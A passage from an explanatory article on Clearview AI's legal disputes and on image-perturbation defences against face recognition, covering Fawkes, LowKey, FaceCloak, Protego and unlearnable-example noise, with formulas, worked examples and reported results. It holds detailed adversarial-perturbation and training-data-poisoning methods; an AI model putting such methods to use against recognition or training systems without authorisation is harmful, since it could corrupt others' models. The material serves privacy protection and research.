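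The two lines of reasoning could lead to different results for a model trainer. If a web photograph is not "publicly available", as in British Columbia, a trainer needs consent just as a search company does. Under a test of reasonable purpose, a university studying face recognition would have a stronger case than a company selling searches of people who never agreed to them.

Clearview's location was less of an obstacle in the Canadian courts than in the British ones. In British Columbia, the test was whether its business had a "real and substantial connection" to the province. Osler, another law firm, reports that the appeal judges found such a connection even after Clearview had stopped marketing there. The Alberta judges likewise noted that Clearview had set up its business in a way that made collecting Albertans' pictures unavoidable.

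### Enforcing a ruling against a company abroad

French and Dutch regulators have no easy way to collect fines from Clearview. They can have a local company's bank account seized if necessary, but Clearview's offices and money are in the United States. Courts in most American states recognise foreign money judgments under a model law that excludes fines and penalties.

Regulators have had more success with Clearview's customers. Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 because officers had used the service without authorisation. Clearview stopped operating in Canada in July 2020, after the privacy commissioners opened their investigation. These measures reduce searches by local police, but American police can still search for Swedish and Canadian faces, which may remain in the database.

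In 2024 the Dutch regulator announced that it was looking into whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. In October 2025 noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, who could face arrest if they travelled to Europe.

Clearview also says it cannot do what some of the orders require. It told the British Columbia commissioner that the recommendations were "impossible" to carry out, although the order demands only "best efforts" to delete residents' images and biometric data. Its objection has some merit, because a photograph seldom shows which province someone lives in. Clearview would also need to keep some record of a person's face to recognise it and exclude it from future scrapes.

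However, Clearview had already agreed to similar measures for people in Illinois, where it faced lawsuits. It promised to stop collecting their facial data and to block clients from searching the data it already held. When the British Columbia commissioner asked about this, Clearview said it could not do the same for people in the province and, Canadian Lawyer reports, did not explain why.

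## Cloaking photographs so that a system learns the wrong face

Deletion orders come after a photograph has been copied, and Clearview has resisted most of the orders against it. People can act earlier by altering their pictures before they post them, and the best-known method is cloaking. A cloak is a small change to a photograph's pixels, meant to be barely visible to people, that moves the photograph's embedding away from where the owner's face would normally put it. A company that stores the cloaked picture then links the owner's name to a misplaced embedding, so an ordinary photograph of the owner, taken later by someone else, should no longer match it.

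Cloaking requires no change to the later photograph that the system tries to identify (the query), whereas a disguise changes how the person looks in it. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) designed coloured patterns for people to wear on their faces, and earlier researchers printed glasses and hat stickers for the same purpose. A disguise can work even if the database is full of clear photographs of the wearer, but only while they have it on.

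A cloaked portrait should still look like the person in it, whereas some anonymising programs replace the face with a generated one. Wenger and colleagues note that the generated faces tend to have a different shape, skin tone or hair colour, which defeats the purpose of sharing a picture with friends.

### How Fawkes computes a cloak

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, introduced cloaking as a tool for individuals. The team, at the University of Chicago, included all four authors of the later survey by Wenger and colleagues. Their program, Fawkes, changes a photograph so that a feature extractor gives it nearly the same embedding as a picture of somebody else, called the target:

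1. Fawkes takes several candidate targets from a public set of labelled faces and computes each candidate's average embedding. It measures how far this is from the nearest of the owner's photographs, and picks the candidate for whom that distance is largest.
2. It pairs each of the owner's photographs with a randomly chosen picture of the target.
3. It searches for a separate cloak for each photograph.

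Suppose Alice has two photographs, at distances of 0.9 and 1.4 from Carl's average embedding and 1.1 and 1.2 from Diana's. Fawkes compares the smaller distance for each person, 0.9 for Carl and 1.1 for Diana, and picks Diana as the target because hers is larger. Shan and colleagues illustrated the method with the actor Patrick Dempsey as the target for Gwyneth Paltrow.

In the third step, Fawkes looks for the cloak that solves

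$$\min_{\delta}\ \|f(x+\delta)-f(x_T)\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,\,x+\delta)<\rho$$

Here *x* is Alice's photograph, δ is the cloak, *x* + δ is the cloaked photograph and *x*<sub>T</sub> is the target's picture. As in the FaceNet formula, *f* is the feature extractor and the double bars stand for distance. The "min" means that Fawkes changes δ to bring the two embeddings as close together as possible. The second part of the formula keeps the visible difference between the original and the cloaked photograph, measured by *d*, within a budget ρ.

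Shan and colleagues measured *d* with DSSIM, a score based on changes to an image's local structure, and usually set the budget at 0.007. The program penalises a cloak only if it exceeds the budget. If a cloak scores 0.009, for example, the program adds a multiple of the 0.002 excess to the distance it is minimising.

To find the cloak, the program calculates how a slight change to each pixel would move the embedding, adjusts the pixels accordingly and repeats this 1,000 times. Each face picture in these experiments was 224 by 224 pixels, which gave it about 150,000 colour values. Tiny changes to many of these values can add up to a large change in the embedding.

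Shan and colleagues used a target because it gives the search a direction, which simply moving the embedding as far as possible from its starting point would not. The target also avoids extreme embeddings, which a collector could easily notice.

### Alice's cloaked reference image

In the earlier example, Alice's reference image had the embedding (1.0, 0.0), Bob's had (0.0, 1.0), and a street camera's picture of Alice landed at (0.95, 0.31). Suppose now that Alice cloaked her portrait before posting it, that the cloak moved it to (−0.6, 0.8), and that this is the only picture of her in the database. The street photograph has not changed, and its distances are

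- to Alice's cloaked reference image: √((0.95 + 0.6)² + (0.31 − 0.8)²) ≈ 1.63
- to Bob's reference image: 1.17, as before

Bob's entry is now closer to Alice's real face than her own entry is, so a system that always returns the nearest entry identifies her as Bob. The target is not part of this calculation and need not be in the database.

A system with the earlier cut-off of 1.1 would instead return no name, because both squared distances, about 2.64 and 1.38, are above it. Either result protects Alice, but naming Bob could place him somewhere he has never been.

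### How well Fawkes did in its first tests

Shan and colleagues usually assumed that a collector would take an already trained extractor and train one extra layer on top to tell known people apart. They trained this layer on cloaked pictures of one person and ordinary pictures of everyone else. The protection rate was the share of that person's unaltered test pictures that the system assigned to another name.

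When Fawkes and the collector used the same extractor, the protection rate was 100%. The rate also rose with the number of people the system had to distinguish, from 68% with two people to over 99% with more than six. A system trained on few people divides the map of faces into large areas, so the owner's real face may still fall inside the area labelled with her name.

A photo owner rarely knows which extractor a collector will use, so she must compute the cloak on a substitute, called a surrogate model, and hope that it works on the collector's too. Ordinary cloaks transferred poorly between extractors. In one example, a cloak that worked on its surrogate moved the embeddings only slightly in a different extractor. Shan and colleagues therefore trained their surrogates further on perturbed pictures, which made them less sensitive to small changes. A cloak that still moves the embedding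 in such a network is more likely to work on others. These "robust" cloaks gave 95% to 100% protection for every combination of four extractors and two sets of public figures.

To test commercial services, the researchers collected 82 photographs of one team member, uploaded 50 as labelled pictures and used the other 32 as queries. Without cloaks, the services of Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Face++ recognised every query. Ordinary cloaks prevented recognition of 100% of the queries at Microsoft, 34% at Amazon and none at Face++. Robust cloaks prevented recognition of every query at all three.

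This was an impressive result in 2020, but it came from one person's photographs. Protection also depended on the collector having few unaltered pictures of the owner. In one test, the collector's extractor had much more training on perturbed pictures than the surrogate had, and robust cloaks protected only 64% of queries until the researchers made the cloaks more visible. Shan and colleagues acknowledged that the system was not future-proof, and later models defeated it.

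### LowKey and larger databases

In *LowKey*, Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) objected that the Fawkes tests did not resemble real face recognition. Most operators compare embeddings from an already trained extractor rather than training on each person, and their databases have far more than 50 pictures. Police often review a list of possible matches, so pushing the right person out of first place may not be enough.

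Their own tool, LowKey, assumes that the collector will search for the nearest embeddings. It has no target person, and instead moves the picture away from its original embedding in four extractors at once. Leaving out scaling factors, it looks for the altered picture *x*′ that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4}\Big(\|f_i(A(x))-f_i(A(x'))\|^2+\|f_i(A(x))-f_i(A(G(x')))\|^2\Big)-\alpha\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x')$$

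The original photograph is *x*, and *f*<sub>i</sub> is one of the four extractors. *A* detects and aligns the face and shrinks it to 112 by 112 pixels, as a real system would, and *G* applies a slight blur. The first distance compares the altered picture with the original. The second does the same after blurring the altered picture, so LowKey has to find changes that survive some smoothing. LPIPS uses another neural network to estimate how different the two pictures look, and α sets how heavily this difference counts against the cloak.

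Cherepanova and colleagues ran their main test on FaceScrub, a set of over 100,000 pictures of 530 public figures. They picked 100 of these people at random and altered all their pictures in the database, but left the query pictures unaltered. For the test of Amazon's service, the database also held a million pictures of strangers. Microsoft's service trained on the people in its database, so its test included only the 530 public figures. The table gives the share of searches that found the right person, so lower figures mean better protection.

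| Pictures in the database | Amazon, first match | Amazon, top 50 | Microsoft, first match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Altered with Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| Altered with LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

Cherepanova and colleagues used Fawkes at its strongest setting, yet their poor figures for it seem to contradict its earlier 100% protection rate. The way the two teams counted failures may partly explain the difference. In the Fawkes test, Amazon returned a match only if the similarity exceeded a threshold, whereas the LowKey test counted the nearest match. If a weaker cloak had moved Alice's entry only to (0.10, 0.99), its squared distance to the street photograph would be about 1.18. This is above the cut-off of 1.1, so a system with a threshold would return no match. But Bob's entry is farther away, at 1.38, so a search for the nearest entry would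 still find Alice.

Using several surrogates helped LowKey's cloaks work against other networks. When the researchers computed cloaks on a single 50-layer network, that network listed the right person among its top 50 matches in only 0.4% of searches, but a network with a different architecture still did so in 53%. When they computed cloaks on four surrogates together, four other networks listed the right person in the top 50 in 2.4% to 4.2% of searches. All eight networks had been trained on MS-Celeb-1M, which may have made the transfer easier. On a second set of faces, the range for the same four networks rose to 4.5% to 15.1%.

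Large photographs were harder to protect. In a test with full-size pictures of ten people, altered with LowKey at its strongest setting, Amazon's system still listed the right person among its top 50 matches in 32.5% of searches. The figure fell to 11% when the database held only five pictures of each person, so Cherepanova and colleagues suggested changing profile pictures less often.

Both tools could visibly alter a photograph. Fawkes could leave marks that resembled a moustache or lines on the nose, while LowKey changed the texture of the skin and added spots. When Cherepanova and colleagues made LowKey's changes somewhat smaller, Amazon's top-50 figure rose from 2.4% to 17.2%. These results describe the services as they were around 2020, and later models have learned to recognise people despite LowKey too.

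### Why a cloaked picture can still train an extractor

Fawkes and LowKey both corrupt what a system stores about a known person. *FoggySight* (Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno, 2021), another tool of this kind, has many people alter their photographs together, so that a search for one of them returns many decoys. The table places these tools among the five stages that Wenger and colleagues distinguish.

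| Stage | What a tool tries to disrupt | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting images | The copying itself | Limits on bulk downloads |
| Preparing them | Detection of the face, or the identity it shows | Patterned T-shirts, face replacement |
| Training the extractor | What the network learns about faces in general | Noise that makes pictures hard to learn from |
| Building the database | The entry stored under a name | Fawkes, LowKey, FoggySight |
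| Matching an unknown face | The query | Patterned glasses, patterns worn on the face |

A cloaked picture of Alice still shows her face, and its label usually groups it correctly with her other pictures, so the network can still use two cloaked pictures of her as a matching pair in training. Even if the network learned nothing from her cloaked pictures, little training data would be lost, because fifty pictures would make up about 0.001% of the MegaFace training set.

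This can be easy to miss because "training" in the Fawkes experiments usually meant fitting a last layer to a list of known people. Shan and colleagues also trained complete networks on a scraped set that included one person's cloaked pictures, and these networks misidentified all of that person's unaltered pictures. But each network had an output for every person in the set, so it had learned the wrong appearance for one name. The test did not measure whether cloaking reduced the pictures' contribution to the network's general ability to compare faces.

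*Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protective changes to images, lists more than 40 methods against recognition and treats noise aimed at training as a separate category.

The developers of cloaking tools have also relied on scraped face images. The Fawkes team trained its surrogate models on VGGFace2 and CASIA-WebFace, and LowKey's were trained on MS-Celeb-1M. A photo owner who uses either tool therefore benefits from pictures of people who were never asked for permission.

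### One mask for all of a person's pictures

Computing a new cloak for every picture is slow. On the same graphics card, Fawkes averaged 54 seconds per picture and LowKey 32. In *OPOM* ("one person one mask"), Zhong and Deng (2022) proposed computing a single pattern that a person could add to all their photographs and videos. In *Personalized Privacy Protection Mask Against Unauthorized Facial Recognition*, Chow, Hu and colleagues (2024) used several surrogate models to make such masks work on unknown extractors. Once the mask is ready, a phone can apply it instantly. Both methods needed several photographs of the person, which someone worried about privacy may not want to upload to the server that computes the mask.

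Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image*, removed that requirement with a system called FaceCloak. It computes the embedding of one photograph and gives it to an image generator, which produces eight synthetic pictures of the same person with different expressions, lighting and poses. FaceCloak then looks through a collection of other people's faces for the one nearest to the owner and the one farthest away. It searches for a mask δ that minimises

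$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\Big(\|f(S_i+\delta)-f(G^-)\|-\|f(S_i+\delta)-f(G^+)\|\Big)$$

*S*<sub>i</sub> is one of the synthetic pictures, *G*<sup>−</sup> is the farthest face and *G*<sup>+</sup> is the nearest. A synthetic picture that starts at a distance of 1.6 from the farthest face and 0.5 from the nearest contributes 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1 to the sum. If the mask changes these distances to 0.7 and 1.3, the contribution becomes −0.6. Including the nearest face makes the search move the picture away from that face as well as towards the distant one.

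The mask may change most colour values, which run from 0 to 255, by up to 8. The limit is 32 around the eyes, nose and mouth, which matter most for recognition, and in finely detailed areas, where people are less likely to notice changes.

Yahn and colleagues tested FaceCloak on 500 people each from MegaFace and MS-Celeb-1M. They added thousands of pictures of strangers to the database and counted a search as protected if the nearest match was somebody else. Averaged over six recognition models, protection was 85% to 88% on MegaFace, depending on the surrogate, and about 81% on MS-Celeb-1M, though another comparison in the paper gives 87.5% for the latter. The best earlier reusable masks averaged 77% to 82% on MegaFace and 65% to 68% on MS-Celeb-1M.

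In these searches, the masked picture was the query, and the person's other photographs were in the database, apparently unmasked. Alice's situation is the reverse, because her database entry is cloaked and the street photograph is unaltered. The distance between any two pictures is the same either way. But a masked query protects someone if a stranger's picture is closer to it than their own photographs are, while a cloaked entry protects Alice only if a stranger's picture is closer to her street photograph than the cloaked entry is. The results are therefore encouraging for cloaking entries in a reference database but do not test it directly. Yahn and colleagues did not train an extractor on masked pictures, so they did not test protection against training.

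### When the query is also cloaked

A company may also search with a picture that its owner has cloaked, such as one copied from her own page. Tools that move all of a person's pictures in the same direction are weak against this kind of search. If another of Alice's cloaked portraits were at (−0.5, 0.87), it would be only about 0.12 from her cloaked reference image, and the system would match them easily.

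In *Protego*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found this weakness in earlier reusable masks and built a tool of the same name to avoid it. The tool defines its mask on a flattened map of the face's surface, then bends it to fit the pose and expression in each picture. It calculates the mask to move masked pictures away from unmasked ones and from each other, so that small differences in expression produce very different embeddings.

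Wang and colleagues tested Protego on 20 celebrities from FaceScrub and 20 from LFW, using ready-made, publicly available extractors. For a person with 92 pictures in the database, for example, the researchers retrieved the 92 entries nearest to each query and calculated the share that showed that person. On FaceScrub, this share was 71.68% without protection. It fell to 1.05% or less when only the queries or only the person's database entries had masks, and to 18.09% when both did. The results on LFW were similar.

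Protego is the most relevant recent test for someone worried about Clearview's database, because it covers cloaked entries as well as cloaked queries. Even so, a search that finds 18% of a person's pictures may return one with her name on it. FaceCloak moves all of a person's pictures towards one distant face and may well have the weakness that Protego was designed to fix, but Yahn and colleagues did not test it with cloaked pictures as both entries and queries. Both methods assume that the extractor has already been trained, and neither addresses the use of pictures in training.

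### Comparing recent results

Other recent tools use image generators to alter a face more naturally, and their developers often measure success differently. *Flux-Guard* (2026), for example, used services from Face++ and the Chinese company Aliyun to measure how closely an altered face matched another person chosen as the target. A close match does not show that the picture escapes recognition, because an altered picture can resemble somebody else and still match the person it shows.

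Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, examined how researchers had tested 13 methods published since 2021. They could confirm that the tests aligned the face, as real systems do, for only the earliest method. When they added alignment to their own tests, the protection rate of a standard method fell from about 55% to 24%, while that of a newer method they had developed fell only from 93% to 86%. Accounting for alignment when calculating the cloak, as LowKey had done in 2021, removed most of the loss.

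Yahn and colleagues also found two papers that reported different scores for the same method, on the same pictures and with nominally the same thresholds. The scores differed by up to 23.7 percentage points on one recognition model, which makes small leads hard to interpret. In a separate test of whether two pictures show the same person, FaceCloak beat the next best method by an average of 3.6 points across four models, but the researchers had taken the other methods' scores from one of those two papers instead of running the methods themselves.

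## Noise that stops a model learning a face

A cloak changes where an existing feature extractor places a photograph, but the cloaked photograph can still help to train an extractor. To prevent this, researchers have developed unlearnable examples, which interfere with the training itself. These are pictures with a faint perturbation that gives a network an easy false cue to each label. A network that relies on the cue labels the training pictures correctly without learning much about the faces, and then does badly on ordinary photographs.

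The method relies on the way networks learn from their errors. A picture that a network already gets right hardly changes the network's weights, just as a FaceNet triplet that satisfies the formula has no effect. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) therefore searched for noise that makes the training error as small as possible from the start. Most attacks on image classifiers instead search for noise that makes the error large.

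### The double minimisation

Huang and colleagues' program computes the noise by solving

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\min_{\delta_i}\ L\big(f'_{\theta}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

Each of the *n* photographs *x*<sub>i</sub> has a label *y*<sub>i</sub>, such as "person 12", and added noise δ<sub>i</sub>. The surrogate model *f*′ has weights θ. *L* is the loss, a penalty for wrong or uncertain answers. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, so the loss is 2.30 when that probability is 10% and 0.01 when it is 99%. The condition on the right limits the change in any colour value to ε, usually 8 on the scale from 0 to 255.

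The inner "min" adjusts the noise and the outer one adjusts the weights, both to lower the same loss. The program alternates between them:

1. It trains the surrogate briefly on the pictures with their current noise. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, this takes ten small batches.
2. It holds the weights fixed and works out, for every colour value in a picture, whether raising or lowering it would reduce the loss. It moves each value by a tenth of the limit, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats this 20 times.
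3. It counts how many noisy pictures the surrogate still gets wrong, and returns to step 1 unless the share is below 1%.

Step 1 has to be short because a surrogate that trained for longer could learn the content of the pictures and classify them correctly without any noise, which would leave step 2 with little to improve.

### A false cue in four pixels

Suppose a trainer has two photographs of Alice and two of Bob, each with four pixels and one brightness value per pixel. Alice adds the pattern (+2, −2, +2, −2) to her pictures, and Bob adds the opposite, (−2, +2, −2, +2), to his. The classifier adds the first and third values and subtracts the second and fourth. It labels a picture "Alice" if the result is positive and "Bob" if it is negative.

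| Photograph | Without noise | With noise | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, training | 120, 121, 119, 117 | 122, 119, 121, 115 | 9 | Alice |
| Alice, training | 84, 86, 87, 88 | 86, 84, 89, 86 | 5 | Alice |
| Bob, training | 101, 100, 103, 102 | 99, 102, 101, 104 | −6 | Bob |
| Bob, training | 140, 142, 143, 142 | 138, 144, 141, 144 | −9 | Bob |
| Alice, street | 95, 94, 96, 95 | none added | 2 | Alice |
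| Alice, street | 130, 131, 129, 129 | none added | −1 | Bob |
| Bob, street | 110, 110, 112, 111 | none added | 1 | Alice |
| Bob, street | 77, 79, 78, 79 | none added | −3 | Bob |

The patterns shift the score by 8, up for Alice and down for Bob, while the training pictures contribute only between −3 and 2. The classifier therefore gets all four training photographs right from the patterns alone. If it converted scores into probabilities in the standard way, even its least certain answer, the score of 5, would have a probability of 99.3% and a loss of 0.007. With a loss that small, further training would hardly change the classifier, although it has learned nothing about either face. The street photographs have no pattern, and the classifier gets two of the four right, no better than guessing.

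### One pattern per picture or one per person

In the example, all of a person's pictures have the same pattern, which Huang and colleagues call class-wise noise. The three steps above produce sample-wise noise, which is different for every picture. To make class-wise noise, the program builds up a single pattern over all the pictures with the same label.

Both kinds of noise worked well when Huang and colleagues applied them to an entire training set. On CIFAR-10, a network's accuracy on clean pictures fell from about 95% to 20% with sample-wise noise and 16% with class-wise noise. Guessing would give 10%. On larger photographs of 100 kinds of objects, class-wise noise reduced accuracy from 77% to under 3%. The noise also worked on three types of network other than the surrogate.

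Class-wise noise has practical advantages for a photo owner. Generating it took about 10% of the time needed to train an ordinary model, compared with 60% for sample-wise noise, and the owner could add the finished pattern to later photographs. It was also harder to counteract. When the trainer blended random pairs of pictures during training, a common technique called Mixup, accuracy on CIFAR-10 recovered to 59% with sample-wise noise but only to 18% with class-wise noise. But a trainer can find class-wise noise more easily, by looking for what all of one person's pictures have in common. The owner also needs a pattern that no one else uses, because the network could not use the same pattern to tell two people apart.

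Random class-wise patterns, made without optimisation, also misled the network, but only after it had learned some real content, so a trainer could avoid the problem by stopping training early. Random noise that differed from picture to picture did not mislead the network.

Huang and colleagues thought the two kinds worked differently, because sample-wise noise has no obvious link to the label. Later researchers found that even a simple linear classifier, like the one in the example, could sort such noise by label. This suggests that sample-wise noise also acts as a shared cue, though a less visible one.

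### The face experiment

To test the method on faces, Huang and colleagues used CASIA-WebFace, the 2014 set of pictures of 10,575 celebrities. They chose 50 people at random, less than 0.5%, and replaced their training pictures with noisy versions. Because a real photo owner would not have the trainer's data, the researchers computed the noise using a separate set of 100 people. They then trained a different type of network on the mix of clean and noisy pictures.

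**The network correctly identified the person in 86% of the clean test pictures of other people, but in only 16% of those of the 50 protected people.** Random guessing among 10,575 names would be right about 0.01% of the time, so the network had still learned something about the protected faces. But the difference of 70 percentage points is large, and achieving it did not require anyone else to take part.

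The test used a network with a separate output for each person in its training set. Most identification systems instead compare embeddings, and the same noise was far less effective on that task.

### What later methods changed

Adversarial training was the most effective countermeasure that Huang and colleagues tried. At each step, the trainer perturbs the images further to raise the loss, and trains the network to classify them correctly anyway. This makes faint cues unreliable, so the network has to learn more robust features. Training this way on the protected CIFAR-10 pictures brought accuracy back up to 85%.

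Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, responded with robust error-minimising noise (REM), which anticipates the trainer's perturbation. In the earlier formula, the part in square brackets becomes

$$\min_{\|u_i\|\le r}\ \max_{\|a_i\|\le s}\ L\big(f'_{\theta}(x_i+u_i+a_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The owner's noise is *u*<sub>i</sub>, with limit *r*, and the trainer's is *a*<sub>i</sub>, with limit *s*. The program searches for owner's noise that keeps the loss small even when the trainer adds the noise that raises it most. The owner's limit must be larger than the trainer's, because otherwise the trainer could choose *a*<sub>i</sub> = −*u*<sub>i</sub> and cancel the owner's noise. Fu and colleagues also had to average over random changes to the pictures, since ordinary data augmentation could undo the protection without this step.

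REM resisted adversarial training better than the original noise, but only partly prevented learning. *DiffUE* (Meerza, Ozturk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on CIFAR-10, using adversarial training that could change each pixel value by up to 4. The network reached 77% accuracy with the original noise and 65% with REM, compared with 87% on clean pictures. Without adversarial training, the same REM noise was less effective than the original, and the network reached 31% accuracy with REM compared with 12% with the original noise.

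Other researchers tried to make noise that takes less computation and transfers between datasets. Transferable unlearnable examples (TUE) use noise that is as similar as possible within each class and as different as possible between classes, to keep it easy to sort by class when added to another dataset. Linearly separable perturbations (LSP) need no surrogate model and give each class its own arrangement of patches. They take seconds to generate, but the patches can be visible.

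*Segue* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method designed for faces that trains a second network to produce the noise. This generator takes a photograph and a code for the person's label, and outputs the noise in a single pass. Its developers trained it alternately with a surrogate model, while blurring, flipping and sharpening the pictures so that the noise would withstand such changes. If there are no labels, a program first sorts the faces into groups and uses the group numbers as labels.

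The table compares these methods in two tests on faces. The Segue test used ten people and 1,300 training pictures, and *Unlearnable Faces* (Oh, Park and Lee, 2026) used 50 people. The figures are accuracies on clean pictures, so lower figures mean better protection.

| Noise | Ten people (guessing: 10%) | 50 people (guessing: 2%) | Time to protect the ten-person set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 70.0% | |
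| Original (2021) | 12.5% | 7.4% | 35 minutes |
| REM | 11.5% | 18.0% | 1.9 hours |
| TUE | 33.5% | 69.7% | 2 hours |
| LSP | 31.5% | 68.3% | 4.5 seconds |
| Segue | 10.5% | 3.4% | 2.2 seconds |

The time for Segue does not include training the generator. TUE and LSP gave partial protection in the first test and practically none in the second, so their success on objects did not carry over reliably to faces. The original noise did well in both, but according to the Segue paper, its success depended on which network the trainer used. When the trainer used Inception-V3, which is quite unlike the surrogate, accuracy was 73% with the original noise and 10.5% with Segue.

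Segue's 3.4% comes from a test in which Oh and colleagues supplied the correct label for each person. They argue that someone protecting new users would not have labels that the generator was trained on. Both tests also used full-size face pictures. Cropping and compression can remove much of this protection, and Oh and colleagues designed their own method, LPID, to withstand cropping.

Meerza and colleagues' method, DiffUE, changes a picture's general appearance instead of its individual pixels. It uses a diffusion autoencoder, an image generator that splits a photograph into a list of 512 numbers for its overall content and a second code for its fine detail. DiffUE runs the double minimisation on the 512 numbers and then rebuilds the picture, which may come out with slightly different lighting or tones. Under the adversarial training described above, the network reached only 17% accuracy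 on CIFAR-10, compared with 47% when the pictures were altered with the best competing method. Photographers, digital artists and other content creators found 98.5% of DiffUE's pictures acceptable, the same share as for unaltered ones, compared with 19% of those altered with REM.

These are the best recent results against adversarial training, but they are less informative about faces. Meerza and colleagues' only accuracy test on face pictures gave 50.2%, which they describe as nearly random, so the network was apparently choosing between two attributes instead of naming people. With the original noise, accuracy on the same test was 56%. These figures don't show whether DiffUE would stop a network learning who someone is.

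In their survey of protective changes to images, Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had tested most methods mainly against opponents who adapt little or not at all.

### What the proofs guarantee

All the results so far come from experiments with particular networks, and a photo owner might reasonably want a guarantee against any network. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, offer a limited one. They train a surrogate on the noisy pictures, make many copies of it with small random changes to the weights, and measure each copy's accuracy on clean pictures. From these accuracies they calculate a ceiling:

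$$\bar{q}=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here *q* is the desired probability, σ is the size of the random changes, and η is how far the centre of those changes may move from the surrogate's own weights. Φ gives the share of cases below a given point on the normal bell curve. The ceiling is the accuracy that a share q̄ of the copies do not exceed. For a probability of 90% and η equal to σ, q̄ is about 98.9%. With 1,000 copies, the ceiling is roughly the 989th-lowest accuracy, plus a small allowance for sampling error.

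The guarantee is that a model whose weights are drawn at random from this neighbourhood will, with probability at least *q*, be no more accurate on clean pictures than the ceiling. It does not cover models outside the neighbourhood, and a trainer who uses a different architecture or starts from other random weights will probably end up outside it. It also does not cover someone who searches the neighbourhood for good weights instead of drawing them at random. Wang and colleagues tried such a search by taking a network trained on the original 2021 noise and training it further on 5% to 10% of the clean CIFAR-10 pictures, allowing only small changes to the weights. Its accuracy rose from about 10% to nearly 80%.

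Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, alter pictures to raise the Bayes error, which is the error rate of the best possible classifier. If 70% of the pictures with a certain appearance show Alice and 30% show Bob, the best answer is "Alice", and it is wrong 30% of the time. The researchers shift pictures towards those of other classes so that the classes overlap more. They prove that, if their program changes the pictures in small enough steps, its estimate of the Bayes error never ends up lower than at the start. The proof does not guarantee that the error will rise by any particular amount, and it concerns the altered pictures, whereas the trainer will use the model on ordinary ones.

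A network trained on only a clean half of CIFAR-10 scored 91.2%. Adding the other half with an earlier kind of noise raised the score slightly, to 92.5%, but adding it with the newer noise reduced the score to 69.7%. A trainer who noticed this could drop the altered pictures and return to 91.2%.

### If the trainer drops the protected pictures

If a company with millions of clean face images finds Alice's noisy pictures and removes them from its training data, whether she benefits depends on what she wanted the noise to achieve.

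Someone who adds noise to her pictures to keep them from contributing to a model succeeds if the company discards them, and partly succeeds even if it keeps them. In one test, Huang and colleagues left a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images clean and added noise to the rest. A network trained on the clean fifth alone scored 84.3%. Adding the noisy images raised the score to about 87%, whereas the same images without noise would have raised it to 95%. The noise therefore removed about three-quarters of the improvement those images could have provided.

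If someone objects to a company using her face without permission or payment, noise that stops the model learning it is a real gain for her, even though the company loses almost nothing. The noise also gives the company a reason to respect her refusal, which a written request might not.

Alice has gained very little protection from identification, because a feature extractor does not need to have learned her face. Huang and colleagues tested a network trained on a set that included 50 protected people. When they used it as a feature extractor, it could still tell whether two clean pictures showed the same protected person, though less accurately than for the others. They attribute this to the thousands of clean faces in the set, and note that the Oxford group had needed only 2,622 people to train VGG Face.

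The extractor failed only when Huang and colleagues added noise to the pictures of all 10,575 people in the training set. They tested it on Labeled Faces in the Wild, measuring how often it gave a matching pair of photographs a higher similarity score than a non-matching pair. This fell from 99.75% to 53%, where guessing would give 50%. Unlearnable noise can therefore disable an extractor, but only if nearly everyone in the training set uses it.

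Trainers can also begin with a model that somebody else trained on clean pictures. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, tested this with objects. They took a network that had already learned from a large public collection and continued its training on protected CIFAR-10 pictures:

| Noise | Untrained network | Pretrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2021) | 16.4% | 61.8% |
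| REM | 15.2% | 74.5% |
| TUE | 10.7% | 82.7% |
| LSP | 13.5% | 54.2% |
| BAIT | 10.2% | 14.4% |

The pretrained network reached 84.1% accuracy on clean pictures. It had already learned useful image features, so it could link them to the labels instead of relying on the false cue.

Li and colleagues' remedy is called BAIT. For example, their program adds the pattern for cats to a picture of a frog and adjusts the pattern until the surrogate classifies the picture as a cat. The pattern therefore has to outweigh the content of the picture, which the earlier methods did not require. BAIT worked well on CIFAR-10 but was not tested on faces. It also assumes that the trainer wants to teach the network new labels, whereas a company that downloads a finished face extractor doesn't need to train it on pictures of Alice.

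Even if a model could learn nothing from Alice's pictures, she would be in roughly the same position as someone outside the training set. In Dulhanty and Wong's experiment, searches found such people only four percentage points less often than people in it. Noise might conceivably make her harder to recognise than if she were absent from the training set, but Huang and colleagues compared the protected people only with people whose clean pictures were in it.

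The noise is more useful against a system that learns a fixed list of people, such as a network that names each user of a website. If every picture of Alice in the training set has the noise, the system may well fail to name her, as happened with most pictures of the 50 people in the face experiment. But most operators use a finished extractor, and the noise is not designed to move the embeddings it produces. A company that drops Alice's picture from its training set can therefore still use it as a reference image under her name.

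## What cropping, compression and cleaning do to protective noise

A photograph changes several times before it reaches a network, and protective noise can mislead the network only if it survives those changes. The website usually recompresses an upload to save space. The trainer's software then finds the face, crops it and resizes it. Researchers long tested unlearnable noise on pictures that had not gone through these steps, and several methods that did well in those tests fail when the steps are included.

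### From the posted file to the training image

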